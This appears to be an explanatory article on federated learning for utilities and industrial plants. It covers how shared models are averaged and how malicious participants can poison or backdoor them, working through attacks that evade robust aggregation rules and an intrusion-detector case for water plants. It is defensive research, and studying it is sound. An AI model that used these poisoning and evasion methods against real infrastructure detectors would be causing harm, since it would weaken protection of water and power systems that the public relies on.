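# Federated learning in critical infrastructure and the risk of corrupted shared models

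## What federated learning is and why infrastructure operators want it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay in many places. Each device or site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared version and sends it out again. Google developed the method for phones, and researchers now propose it for water plants, electricity grids, vehicles and industrial gateways, where the shared model would monitor or help run physical equipment. Because the data stay private, the server cannot check them, so a single dishonest contributor may be able to corrupt the model that all the others rely on.

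*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning". Typed messages and photographs are good training data for keyboard and photo apps, but they are private and bulky, so the researchers wanted to learn from them without uploading them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened the definition to cover whole organisations as well as devices. A device or site that trains locally is a participant (most papers say "client"), and the server is the coordinator. A participant's update is the change that local training makes to the model's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

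### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The coordinator chooses who takes part in each one. It picks phones at random from those that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, but can usually include every participant when they are a handful of organisations. It sends the participants the current parameters and a training program, and each participant runs the program on its own records and returns the results. The coordinator may drop stragglers once enough results have arrived. It then combines the results it has and starts the next round from the new model.

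The formula for combining is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues used a weighted mean and called the method federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the shared parameters at the start of round $t$, $w^k_{t+1}$ for participant $k$'s parameters after local training, $n_k$ for the number of records that participant holds, and $n$ for the total number held by everyone in the round. Because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, the same rule also works on updates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write it in that form:

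$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$$

Suppose two utilities hold 3,000 and 1,000 records, and one parameter of the shared model is 0.50. Local training moves it to 0.60 at the larger utility and to 0.40 at the smaller one, so the updates are +0.10 and −0.10. The updates are weighted 0.75 and 0.25, so the new shared value is 0.50 + 0.075 − 0.025 = 0.55. A real model has thousands or millions of parameters, and the coordinator repeats this calculation for each one.

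Local training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the model's error on a small batch of records. A participant that makes $E$ passes over $n_k$ records in batches of size $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps before it reports. A coordinator could instead average after every step, but that would require far more traffic. McMahan and colleagues found that letting participants do more work between reports cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

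Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not generally give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was much worse than either network when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it made markedly smaller errors on the full set of digits than either one. Federated averaging relies on this second case, because every participant starts each round from the same shared model.

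The same paper left several practical problems out of scope, including participants that "send corrupted updates". Plain averaging is still the most widely used aggregation rule, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms from industry and academia. All 14 offer federated averaging, and 11 list no protection against poisoned updates.

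### Ten utilities and a million phones

Avent and colleagues distinguish federations of organisations, which the literature calls "cross-silo", from fleets of devices, or "cross-device". Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put the size of a cross-silo federation at up to about a hundred participants, while *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a minimum of two and more often dozens or hundreds. Device fleets can have millions of participants. The table gives typical figures and conditions from Avent and colleagues.

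| | Federation of organisations | Fleet of phones or similar devices |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in all | 2 to 100 | 1 million to 10 billion |
| Participants in one round | Most or all | 50 to 5,000 |
| Rounds in which one participant appears | Most or all | Probably one |
| Availability | Almost always | A fraction at any time |
| Identity | Known to the coordinator | No individual identifiers |

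Ten water or electricity utilities that train a model together fall in the middle column. Each takes part in every round and supplies about a tenth of the result if their data sets are of similar size. In a fleet of a million phones, with a thousand devices in each round and a thousand rounds, the average phone contributes once, and its update is one thousandth of that round. Avent and colleagues conclude that an attacker who controls one participant may be insignificant in a fleet but could have an enormous effect among a few organisations. An attacker in such a small group also receives the new model after every round and can adjust the attack accordingly.

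Infrastructure operators have fleets of meters, gateways and vehicles, many of them much smaller than a fleet of phones. In a fleet of 10,000 meters, again with a thousand in each round, the average meter takes part 50 times over 500 rounds. It still contributes only a thousandth of any one round, but it has many chances to affect the model instead of just one. Results from fleets of millions of phones therefore apply only partly to such a fleet.

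### Why operators want it

The first reason infrastructure operators want federated learning is confidentiality. Telemetry, the stream of readings from a plant's sensors and actuators, shows how the plant works and where it is weak. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026), a study of intrusion detectors for water plants, notes that this data is commercially sensitive and subject to rules such as the European Union's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. A shared archive would also be a target for attackers. The US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) warn in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* that attackers can use centralised operating data to plan a more precise attack. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.

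A shortage of useful data gives operators a reason to cooperate. Nijsse and colleagues point out that an isolated plant runs within a narrow range of conditions, has documented few incidents and has almost no telemetry labelled as an attack. A detector trained there tends to do poorly elsewhere. Pooling what ten plants have learned seems the natural remedy, but the benefit depends on the detector. One that learns from labelled attacks gains examples it would otherwise never see. The standard detectors in this field learn only what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when conditions depart from it, so they mostly gain a wider sample of normal conditions.

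Limited bandwidth is another common argument for federated learning, but it holds only in some settings. *Balancing the trilemma* (Pinto, Donoso and Gutierrez, 2026), a survey of federated anomaly detection in cyber-physical systems (systems in which computers sense and control a physical process), lists lower communication load among the benefits. McMahan and colleagues recommended the method more narrowly, for data that are private or are large compared with the model. Camera footage from vehicles is large, but water telemetry often isn't. SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant that researchers use as a testbed, has 51 sensors and actuators. At one reading every five seconds and four bytes a reading, it produces about 3.5 megabytes a day. The larger of the digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained has about 1.66 million parameters, or about 6.7 megabytes at the same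 precision. A water plant that trained a model of that size would upload nearly twice a day's telemetry in every round, so it would need a reason other than bandwidth to use federated learning.

Pinto and colleagues also cite response time. A controller that has to act within a fraction of a second cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so the model has to run on an edge device, a computer at or near the equipment. This is a reason to run the model locally, but an operator could still train it centrally and then install it at every site. Federated learning suits local operation because the computers that run the model can also train it and keep adapting it to fresh data. Pinto and colleagues claim in the same survey that federated learning removes the single point of failure of a central system, but Avent and colleagues observe that the coordinator may itself be one.

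### What central and local training give up

Central training gives up confidentiality, but it lets an engineer with all the records in one place remove faulty readings, compare sites, and trace a strange prediction back to the records behind it. Avent and colleagues note that the usual methods for cleaning poisoned training data need access to those data or to similar data, so they do not work directly in a federation. A plant can upload false records to a central archive as easily as it can train on them, but an engineer can search the archive for them.

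The main drawback of purely local training is that the model can't learn from other sites. The data stay on site, no outsider contributes to the model, and the operator can fit it closely to the plant's own pumps and daily cycle. A corrupted model also does damage at only one site. Local models can still be poisoned, however. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes industrial attack detectors that operators retrain on recent operating data because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach such a detector to overlook a real attack later.

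Federated learning keeps the records private and shares what participants learn from them, but the coordinator cannot tell from a participant's update whether the readings behind it were real. Differences between honest sites make this harder. The data are heterogeneous, meaning that they differ systematically between honest participants. Two water plants, for example, have different equipment, set-points and patterns of demand, so their updates differ even when both are sound. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe how attackers can exploit that variation to manipulate the shared model. An operator whose plant is unusual may also find that a model averaged over ten plants suits it less well than one trained only on its own data, which is a reason to compare the federated model with a local one before joining.

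For a plant with long records and a stable process, local training seems better. The case for federation is strongest where sites are similar, each has too little data on its own, and none is allowed to release its data.

### What a bad shared model does in a plant

Several safeguards protect the users of a phone keyboard trained by federated learning from a bad model. Avent and colleagues explain that the intermediate models of a training run never make live predictions. The finished model goes through manual checks and a staged rollout, so engineers can withdraw it before it reaches many people, and any failure they miss produces poor word suggestions. Infrastructure operators can and should use staged rollouts too, but these catch faults that show up in ordinary use. If a detector misses one particular attack, a rollout won't reveal the fault unless that attack happens during it.

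Pinto and colleagues describe the operation of a cyber-physical system as a loop in which sensors measure the process, software chooses an action, and actuators such as valves and breakers carry it out, changing what the sensors measure next. A corrupted decision can therefore cause physical damage. In their example, a controller receives false readings and over-pressurises a pipeline. A corrupted model in the controller could have the same effect even if the sensor readings were accurate.

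How directly this happens depends on the model's place in the control system. CISA and ASD's ACSC list typical uses at each level. Some modern programmable controllers, the small computers that regulate a single process, run lightweight pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing or holding a known safe state, and there a wrong output can move equipment without human intervention. At higher levels, models look for early signs of faulty equipment, predict maintenance needs or make recommendations to operators. There, the more likely harm is that a model fails to flag a problem. The agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on a model can miss critical safety information when the model does.

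When ten plants train ten separate detectors, an attack that one misses may well be caught by another. If all ten run the same corrupted model, they have the same gap, and an attacker who corrupts it through one plant also weakens detection at the other nine. Nijsse and colleagues argue that federation therefore concentrates risk in the shared model that was supposed to protect every plant. The gap lasts as long as the model stays in use, and intruders are patient. Nijsse and colleagues cite the security company Dragos, which put the average stay of ransomware groups inside operational networks at 42 days in 2025. Suppressing an alarm does not give the attacker control of equipment, so they still have to break into a second plant and get past whatever independent protection it has.

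An intruder who takes over a utility's computers can send updates in its name, so this can happen even if no utility turns against its partners. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, on small municipal utilities where one person handles all the IT and has to hold off foreign states. T&D World's *The Case for Embedding Cybersecurity in Grid Modernization* recounts how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, kept access to the network of the electricity and water departments in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days without disrupting service. Neither account concerns federated learning, and an intruder in an office network would still have to reach the machine that trains the model. But a federation of ten is roughly as trustworthy as its least protected member, which may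 be a small utility like Littleton's.

### The kinds of poisoning

Poisoning is an attack on a model's training. It differs from evasion, in which the attacker manipulates the inputs to a deployed model without changing the model itself. Describing a poisoning attack requires specifying where the attacker interferes and what the attacker wants.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a participant's training records, and the training itself then runs normally. An attacker who can falsify a sensor feed but has no access to the training computer is limited to this. In update poisoning, which many papers call model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself and can send the coordinator any numbers. Because every case of data poisoning ends in an altered update, Avent and colleagues treat it as a special case of update poisoning. They conjecture that update poisoning is provably stronger,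 but they know of no formal proof. However, an attacker may be able to feed false data to many more participants than he could take over completely.

An untargeted attack makes the shared model worse in general. NIST classifies this as "availability" poisoning and notes that standard performance measures usually reveal it, because overall accuracy falls. A targeted attack causes chosen errors while general performance stays normal, so the same measures reveal little. A backdoor is a targeted attack whose error appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. Avent and colleagues describe an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds when a small visual mark is present, but labels them correctly otherwise. In another variant, the pattern occurs naturally, so the classifier labels every green car a bird and the attacker never has to alter an input.

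Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while NIST distinguishes them. The categories themselves also overlap. NIST classifies the case of the retrained industrial detector as availability poisoning, although its effect looks more like that of a targeted attack, since real attacks go undetected while the plant otherwise runs normally.

The attack that Nijsse and colleagues study for water plants shows how the categories combine. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces new readings badly. The attacker adds readings from a particular physical attack to one participant's training data as if they were normal. The shared detector learns to reproduce those readings too, so it raises no alarm when the physical attack happens. This is a targeted attack through data poisoning, with the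 physical attack's signature serving as the pattern.

### How far one participant can pull a plain average

The weakness of federated averaging is a matter of arithmetic, and one number is enough to show it. Let ten participants with equal weight each send a single value. The nine honest values average 1.0. The tenth participant wants the result to be −1.0 and has to find the value $x$ that brings it about:

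$$\frac{9 \times 1.0 + x}{10} = -1.0, \qquad x = -19$$

With 1,000 participants, 999 of them honest with the same average, the equation becomes $(999 + x)/1000 = -1.0$, and the attacker has to send −1,999. In both cases one participant determines the result exactly. A larger federation only means that the attacker must send a value further from the honest average. The required distance is the desired shift, here 2, multiplied by the number of participants.

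The attacker needs some idea of what the other participants will send, which it can roughly guess from the shared model that every participant receives each round. The guess does not need to be accurate. If the nine honest values average 1.1 instead of the expected 1.0, a value of −19 still pulls the overall average down to −0.91.

In the example, the attacker could send a less extreme value if it inflated its record count or had accomplices. Federated averaging weights participants by the number of records they hold, and the coordinator, which cannot see the records, must either trust the reported counts or fix the weights beforehand. A participant that inflates its count until it has half the total weight needs to send only −3. Nijsse and colleagues assume in their main tests that the attacker controls three plants out of ten, and three colluding participants could reach −1.0 by sending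 about −5.7 each. The value required depends on the attacker's share of the total weight, so 100 colluding participants among 1,000 would again have to send −19 each.

A value of −19 stands out among nine values near 1.0, and −1,999 stands out even more. Aggregation rules that cap or discard outlying updates rely on this, but they work only if the coordinator can see individual updates, which some privacy protections prevent. An attacker can try to avoid detection by sending a less extreme value, such as −1.0, which might pass for an update from an honest plant with unusual equipment. That value moves the average of ten participants from 1.0 to 0.8, but the average of 1,000 only to 0.998. Honest participants pull the model back in the following round, so the error does not grow without limit. It persists, however, while the attacker keeps sending corrupted updates, and one of ten utilities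 can do so in every round.

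## Aggregation rules that tolerate malicious participants

Different weights would not have stopped one of the ten participants from dragging the average to −1.0. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that when a coordinator combines updates as a weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights, a single malicious participant can set the result to any value it chooses. Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of malicious or faulty updates, and to do so they have to treat each update according to how it compares with the others or with an outside reference. Much of the literature calls participants that may send anything "Byzantine", after a classic puzzle about treacherous generals, and calls these rules "Byzantine-robust".

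### Medians, trimming and clipping

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle one parameter at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that the participants sent for that parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards a fixed share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest:

$$\text{trimmed mean} = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U} x$$

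Here $n$ is the number of participants and $U$ is the set of values left after trimming.

Suppose the nine honest values in the running example are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0, and the attacker again sends −19. The two middle values of the ten are both 1.0, so the median is 1.0. Trimming one value at each end removes −19 and the honest 1.2, and the remaining eight average 0.975. Sending −1,999 instead of −19 would change neither result, because both rules use only the rank of an extreme value.

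The median works only if most participants are honest, but the coordinator does not have to know how many are malicious. Trimming requires an estimate, since $\beta$ must be at least the malicious share. If a second participant in the example replaced its 1.2 with −19, trimming one value at each end would leave one −19 in, and the result would be about −1.5. Trimming too much discards information from honest participants. Yin and colleagues found that the median is less accurate than the trimmed mean when each participant holds few records, because the median of lopsided data differs from their mean.

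They also tested both rules on handwritten digits divided among 40 machines, two of which trained on reversed labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on). The reversed labels cut the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. These are good results, but the researchers had divided the images at random, so the honest machines all had statistically identical data, which ten utilities would not have.

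Norm clipping keeps every participant in the average but caps the norm, or length, of each update. The norm is the square root of the sum of the update's squared entries. The coordinator scales any longer update down to the cap. With a cap of 1.5, the −19 in the example becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.75. The cap limits how far one participant can move the model in a round, but a malicious update still shifts the average. To choose the cap, the coordinator has to know how long honest updates normally are.

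Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, favour centred clipping, a refinement that measures each update's distance from a guess at the honest average instead of from zero. With a guess of 1.0 and a cap of 0.2, the result in the example is 0.98. The right cap depends on how much honest updates differ, and the researchers left open how to set it automatically. The guarantee they cite for centred clipping covers a malicious share of up to 10%, or one utility in ten.

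### Krum, FoolsGold and FLTrust

Rules that work parameter by parameter can produce a combination of values that no participant sent. Krum avoids this by selecting one complete update. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding participants can defeat the most obvious selection rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One participant sends an extreme update that shifts the average of the whole group. The other sends that shifted average, and the rule selects it because the average has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

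Krum therefore counts only near neighbours. If at most $f$ of $n$ participants are malicious, the score of update $V_i$ is the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it, a set written here as $N_i$:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

The coordinator adopts the update with the lowest score. In the example with $f = 1$, each value has seven neighbours. A value of 1.0 scores 0.08 and −19 scores about 2,788, so Krum returns 1.0.

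The proof behind Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ is the number of malicious participants and $n$ is the total, so it allows at most three malicious participants in ten. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and that their noise is small compared with the gradient they estimate, which gives the direction of improvement. With three malicious participants in ten, the gradient must be more than nine times as large as the typical noise. Gradients shrink as a model approaches its best parameters, so the guarantee no longer applies towards the end of training.

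Krum also discards nine of ten updates. MultiKrum, a variant that Blanchard and colleagues sketched alongside Krum, averages the several updates with the lowest scores. Practitioners tend to prefer it, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) say in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that they are the first to prove it robust.

Krum favors updates that resemble one another, whereas FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, reduces the weight of participants whose updates are too similar. It is designed for an attacker who controls many participants and uses them for one shared aim. The coordinator adds up each participant's updates over the rounds and compares the directions of the totals to measure similarity. This works if honest participants' updates differ and malicious participants' updates are alike. In a federation of ten utilities, a single malicious plant keeps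 its full weight because no other plant is submitting similar updates, while two honest plants of the same design might lose theirs.

In FLTrust, published by Cao, Fang, Liu and Gong in 2021, the coordinator trains on a small clean data set, called the root data, in every round to produce a reference update. It rescales each participant's update to the length of the reference and weights it by the cosine of the angle between the two, counting negative cosines as zero. An update at 60 degrees to the reference gets half weight, and one at 90 degrees or more gets none. The method does not need an honest majority, but the root data must represent what the participants are supposed to learn.

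Someone has to supply the root data, which is awkward for utilities that joined a federation to keep their telemetry at home. Data from one plant would also favour updates from similar plants. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested the effect of biased root data on a data set of customer purchases, and found that the model's accuracy fell from 73.91% to 61.9% when the root data's bias towards some classes rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

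### How differences between honest sites help an attacker

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all limit the influence of updates that are far from the others, so an attacker does best to stay within the range of honest values. The wider that range, the more damage the attacker can do. For example, suppose two federations each have seven honest participants and three malicious ones that copy the lowest honest value. In the first, the sites are similar and the honest values are 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1, 1, 1.05 and 1.1. In the second, they are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. The honest average and the honest median are 1.0 in both, but adding the malicious values lowers the median to 0.975 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

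| Result after three participants copy the lowest value | Similar sites | Different sites |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Median | 0.975 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean, three values off each end | 0.9625 | 0.55 |
| Krum, allowing for three malicious | 0.9 or 0.95 (tied scores) | 0.2 or 0.4 (tied scores) |

The attack has little effect when the sites are similar. When they differ, it halves the median, and the results of all three robust rules end up further from 1.0 than the plain average they were meant to replace. Norm clipping would not help, because the attackers send a value that an honest site also sent. FoolsGold would detect the three identical copies, but it would also reduce the weight of the honest plant the attackers copied.

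Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack, which they call "mimic", on handwritten digits with 25 participants, five of them malicious. They ran one version in which every participant had a similar mix of digits, and another in which they sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so that honest participants saw different digits.

| Accuracy under the mimic attack (%) | Similar data | Heterogeneous data |
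|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Median | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Centred clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 |

Some robust rules failed even without an attacker. The researchers gave 20 honest participants different mixes of digits, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. The participants who held the rare digits always looked like outliers, so the rules kept ignoring them and the model hardly learned those digits. In a federation of utilities, the outlier could be the plant that the others most need to learn from, because it alone has records of an unusual fault.

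Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The coordinator shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less than individual updates do. Under the mimic attack, pairing participants raised accuracy from 64.27% to 78.60% with the median and from 37.33% to 53.15% with Krum. But one malicious member contaminates its whole group. If three of ten utilities are malicious, they can corrupt three of the five pairs, a majority, so bucketing suits federations with a smaller malicious share.

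Mouri and colleagues, however, found that their attack reduced the model's accuracy less as they made the honest data more heterogeneous. This was because the model's accuracy without an attack had already fallen, which left less to lose. An operator in a federation with heterogeneous data is worse off whether or not an attack occurs.

### A limit that no rule can beat

Better rules can reduce this problem, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can remove it in general. Let $\delta$ be the malicious share of participants. Let $\zeta^2$ measure heterogeneity as the average squared distance between one honest participant's gradient and the average honest gradient. Let $\mu$ describe how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. For any training algorithm there is a federation in which

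$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{trained model})\big] - f^\star \;\ge\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\mu}\right)$$

where $f$ is the average error over the honest participants, $f^\star$ is its lowest possible value, and $\Omega$ means "at least some fixed multiple of". In words, the avoidable error that remains grows in proportion to the malicious share and to the square of the differences between honest sites. Doubling those differences quadruples it.

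The proof compares two situations that look identical to the coordinator. Suppose the model has one parameter, and the value 0 best fits the data of seven utilities while 1 best fits the data of three others. If all ten are honest, the best shared value is 0.3. If the three are malicious and only pretend to have such data, the best value for the honest utilities is 0. The coordinator receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The safest choice is 0.15, which is off by 0.15 in both cases, because any other value is further off in one of them. More rounds or more computing power would not help, because the messages don't show whether the three utilities are honest.

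The theorem shows that no aggregation rule can recover the honest optimum in every heterogeneous federation from the updates alone. It does not cover rules that also use outside information, such as clean root data or evidence that a plant's readings are real. When the sites are nearly alike, $\zeta^2$ and the unavoidable error are both close to zero.

Karimireddy and colleagues also describe an exception. If the model has enough parameters to fit every honest participant's data at once, honest gradients all shrink to zero at the same point. Honest updates then become more alike as training proceeds, which makes malicious ones easier to distinguish, and a suitable rule can reach the optimum if the malicious share is small enough. The researchers think a model can fit all the honest data in most realistic settings. That is plausible for recognising digits, but less so when the same pressure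 reading is normal at one plant and a fault at another. No model can fit both plants' data in that case unless it also has an input that tells the plants apart.

The theorem and its exception both concern the model's overall error. A backdoor may add almost nothing to that error, so a rule that comes close to the limit can still let one through. Karimireddy and colleagues leave targeted attacks as an open problem.

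Bareilles and colleagues give a related limit for a single round. They define a rule's robustness coefficient as the largest possible ratio of its squared error to the variance of the honest updates, and prove that no rule can have a coefficient below

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

For ten participants, this is 0.125 with one malicious participant, 0.75 with three and 2 with four. The honest values have a variance of about 0.0036 in the example federation with similar sites and about 0.33 in the one with different sites. With three malicious participants, any rule can therefore be off by at least 0.05 for some set of honest values with the first variance, and by at least 0.5 for some set with the second.

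The popular rules have higher coefficients than this minimum. With three malicious participants in ten, Krum's coefficient lies between 1.3 and 10.2 by the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues, and MultiKrum's lies between 3 and 7.8 when it averages seven updates. MultiKrum's worst-case error is therefore at least twice the unavoidable minimum. The coefficients describe the worst case over everything the attackers could send, so they already account for an attacker who knows the rule.

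### Attackers who know or learn the rule

A utility that joins a federation would probably receive documents explaining how its updates are combined, and an intruder in its network could read them. A defence should therefore still work against an attacker who knows the aggregation rule. The proofs for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean assume such an attacker, but experiments often do not.

Mouri and colleagues tested the same rules against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. In their own attack, XFED, each malicious participant works alone, without knowing the rule or seeing any other participant's update. It uses changes in the shared model between rounds to estimate how much deviation the coordinator will accept. The researchers compared XFED with an attack that Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong published in 2020, in which malicious participants cooperate and know the rule. The table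 gives results for photographs in ten categories, with 50 participants, 20% of them malicious.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Points lost to XFED, rule unknown | Points lost to the 2020 attack, rule known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.54 | 76.54 | 72.15 |
| Median | 82.38 | 26.12 | 34.56 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4 | 51.22 | 52.4 |
| MultiKrum | 81.56 | 21.93 | 12.6 |
| FoolsGold | 85.21 | 53.56 | Not tested |
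| FLTrust | 80.2 | 8.77 | Not tested |

Plain averaging lost 76.54 percentage points of accuracy, which left it at 10%, no better than guessing. The robust rules did better, but they still lost 20 to 50 points, which would make most models useless. Knowing the aggregation rule helped attackers against the median but made little difference against the trimmed mean. Against MultiKrum, it was not enough to overcome the older attack's weaknesses. An operator therefore gains little by keeping the rule secret.

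FLTrust performed best in this test, losing at most 9.4 points to any of the attacks, but none of those attacks was designed with knowledge of FLTrust, so the result may overstate its robustness. FoolsGold was erratic. On handwritten digits, it did badly with few attackers, improved as their number grew, and then got worse again. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where clean root data exist, and otherwise MultiKrum where fewer than 20% of participants are malicious, which means at most one in a federation of ten.

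An attacker who does not know the aggregation rule may still be able to learn to evade it. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes an attack called *Chameleon Poisoning*, or CHAMP, in which the malicious participant trains its updates both to do harm and to avoid detection. It uses indirect feedback from the aggregation process to adjust the balance between these goals in later updates. Across two data sets and nine robust rules, this raised the attack's success rate by an average of 47.07%. A malicious utility would have many chances to learn this way because it takes part in every round.

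In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust and attack in others. Rules with a fixed setting handle this poorly. A coordinator that always trims the three highest and three lowest values discards honest updates when no one attacks, while one that trims only the highest and lowest is vulnerable when three participants attack together. In the proposed defence, the coordinator reduces all updates to the two directions in which they differ most and looks for clusters. It uses a few participants known to be honest to identify the sound cluster, keeps that cluster, then tries to recover honest outliers near its edge.

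Zhang and colleagues report that this method outperformed earlier defences on digits, photographs and news recommendations. However, the attackers in the study did not know the rule. An attacker who knew it might hide changes in the many directions that the reduction discards. The method also needs at least two participants known to be honest, and it isn't obvious which two would qualify in a group of utilities that any intruder might enter.

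*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) assumes a much stronger attacker, one who controls the malicious updates directly, adapts freely, and knows everything the coordinator knows except the random numbers used by its rule, RandEigen. If a rule uses no randomness, an attacker who can predict the honest updates can run the rule on its own computer and adjust a malicious update until it passes. RandEigen's secret random numbers prevent the attacker from working out the exact outcome in advance. Randomness does not overcome the heterogeneity limit, however, because an attacker who sends what an unusual honest plant would send does not need to test the update first.

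### Certificates from voting among separate groups

In FLCert, which Cao, Zhang, Jia and Gong published in 2022, the coordinator divides the participants into groups, and each group trains its own shared model. The groups can use any aggregation rule, even plain averaging. Every model then votes on how to classify an input, and the system returns the most common answer. If the groups don't overlap, a malicious participant can corrupt only its own group's model and so change only one vote.

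This makes it possible to certify individual answers. Let the winning answer have $a$ votes and the runner-up $b$. In the worst case, $m$ corrupted participants sit in $m$ different groups and each moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. The answer stands as long as

$$a - m > b + m, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad m < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Suppose ten groups vote 8 to 2 that a reading is normal. Two corrupted participants can reduce this to 6 to 4, which does not change the answer. Three can make it 5 to 5, and the outcome depends on how the system breaks ties. The certificate for two participants holds regardless of what they send, whether they know the rule, and how much the honest sites differ.

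The certificate can hold despite the heterogeneity limit because it guarantees only that a small number of corrupted participants could not have changed the answer, not that the answer is correct. If eight models classify an intrusion as normal because no plant in their groups has recorded one like it, the certificate still applies to that wrong answer. It also applies to each input separately. A vote of 6 to 4 is not safe against even one corrupted participant, and close votes are most likely in rare or ambiguous conditions, which are often the ones a detector is meant to catch.

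An attacker may not need to corrupt any model. Falsified sensor readings at a plant may lead even sound models to the wrong answer, and someone who controls the computer that counts the votes can change the result directly. The bound is on the number of corrupted participants, so it offers little protection if one contractor maintains the training computers at six of ten utilities and an intruder gets in through that contractor. Voting also works only when the models choose between a few answers, such as "normal" and "attack". Demand forecasts and valve settings are numbers, so they would need a different way of combining the models and a different proof.

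Grouping has a further drawback for small federations. If ten utilities form ten groups, each trains alone and has to let the others use a model built entirely from its own data. Five groups of two would preserve some sharing, and a unanimous vote would still tolerate two corrupted utilities, but a 4 to 1 vote would tolerate only one. In large fleets, the share of corrupted participants that a vote can tolerate can be small. With 1,000 meters in ten groups of 100, an 8 to 2 vote is certified against only two corrupted meters, or 0.2% of the fleet. The operator can increase this tolerance by forming more groups, but each model then learns from fewer meters.

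## Water plants training a shared intrusion detector

Most tests of robust aggregation use handwritten digits or photographs, where errors harm nobody. In a September 2026 preprint, Nijsse and colleagues tested seven aggregation rules on intrusion detectors trained with recordings from water systems. They also propose a defence that is suitable only for physical processes. The coordinator accepts an update only if the participant's training data are consistent with the physics of the plant. For example, a tank should fill when more water flows in than out.

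*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) showed that an attacker can poison a single plant's detector if operators retrain it on recent readings. The attacker shifts sensor readings gradually until the detector accepts, for example, a low level in a tank that is about to overflow. This is difficult because the plant retrains only on readings that raised no alarm, so every shift has to get past the current detector. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that an autoencoder trained on data from the SWaT testbed was strongly resilient to gradual poisoning. A malicious participant in a federation avoids this difficulty because it chooses its own training data and no existing detector screens that data.

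### Ten participants from one plant's record

The detector is an autoencoder. It takes ten consecutive readings from the plant's sensors and actuators, which cover 50 seconds, compresses them into 24 numbers and tries to rebuild the original readings from those. Because 24 numbers cannot hold every detail, the network has to learn the regularities of normal operation, such as which flow goes with which pump. If $x$ is the window of readings, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $d$ the number of values in the window, the detector raises an alarm when

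$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 > \tau$$

Nijsse and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that only 0.5% of windows from clean validation data exceed it. They used three public records.

| Record | Source | Normal operation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
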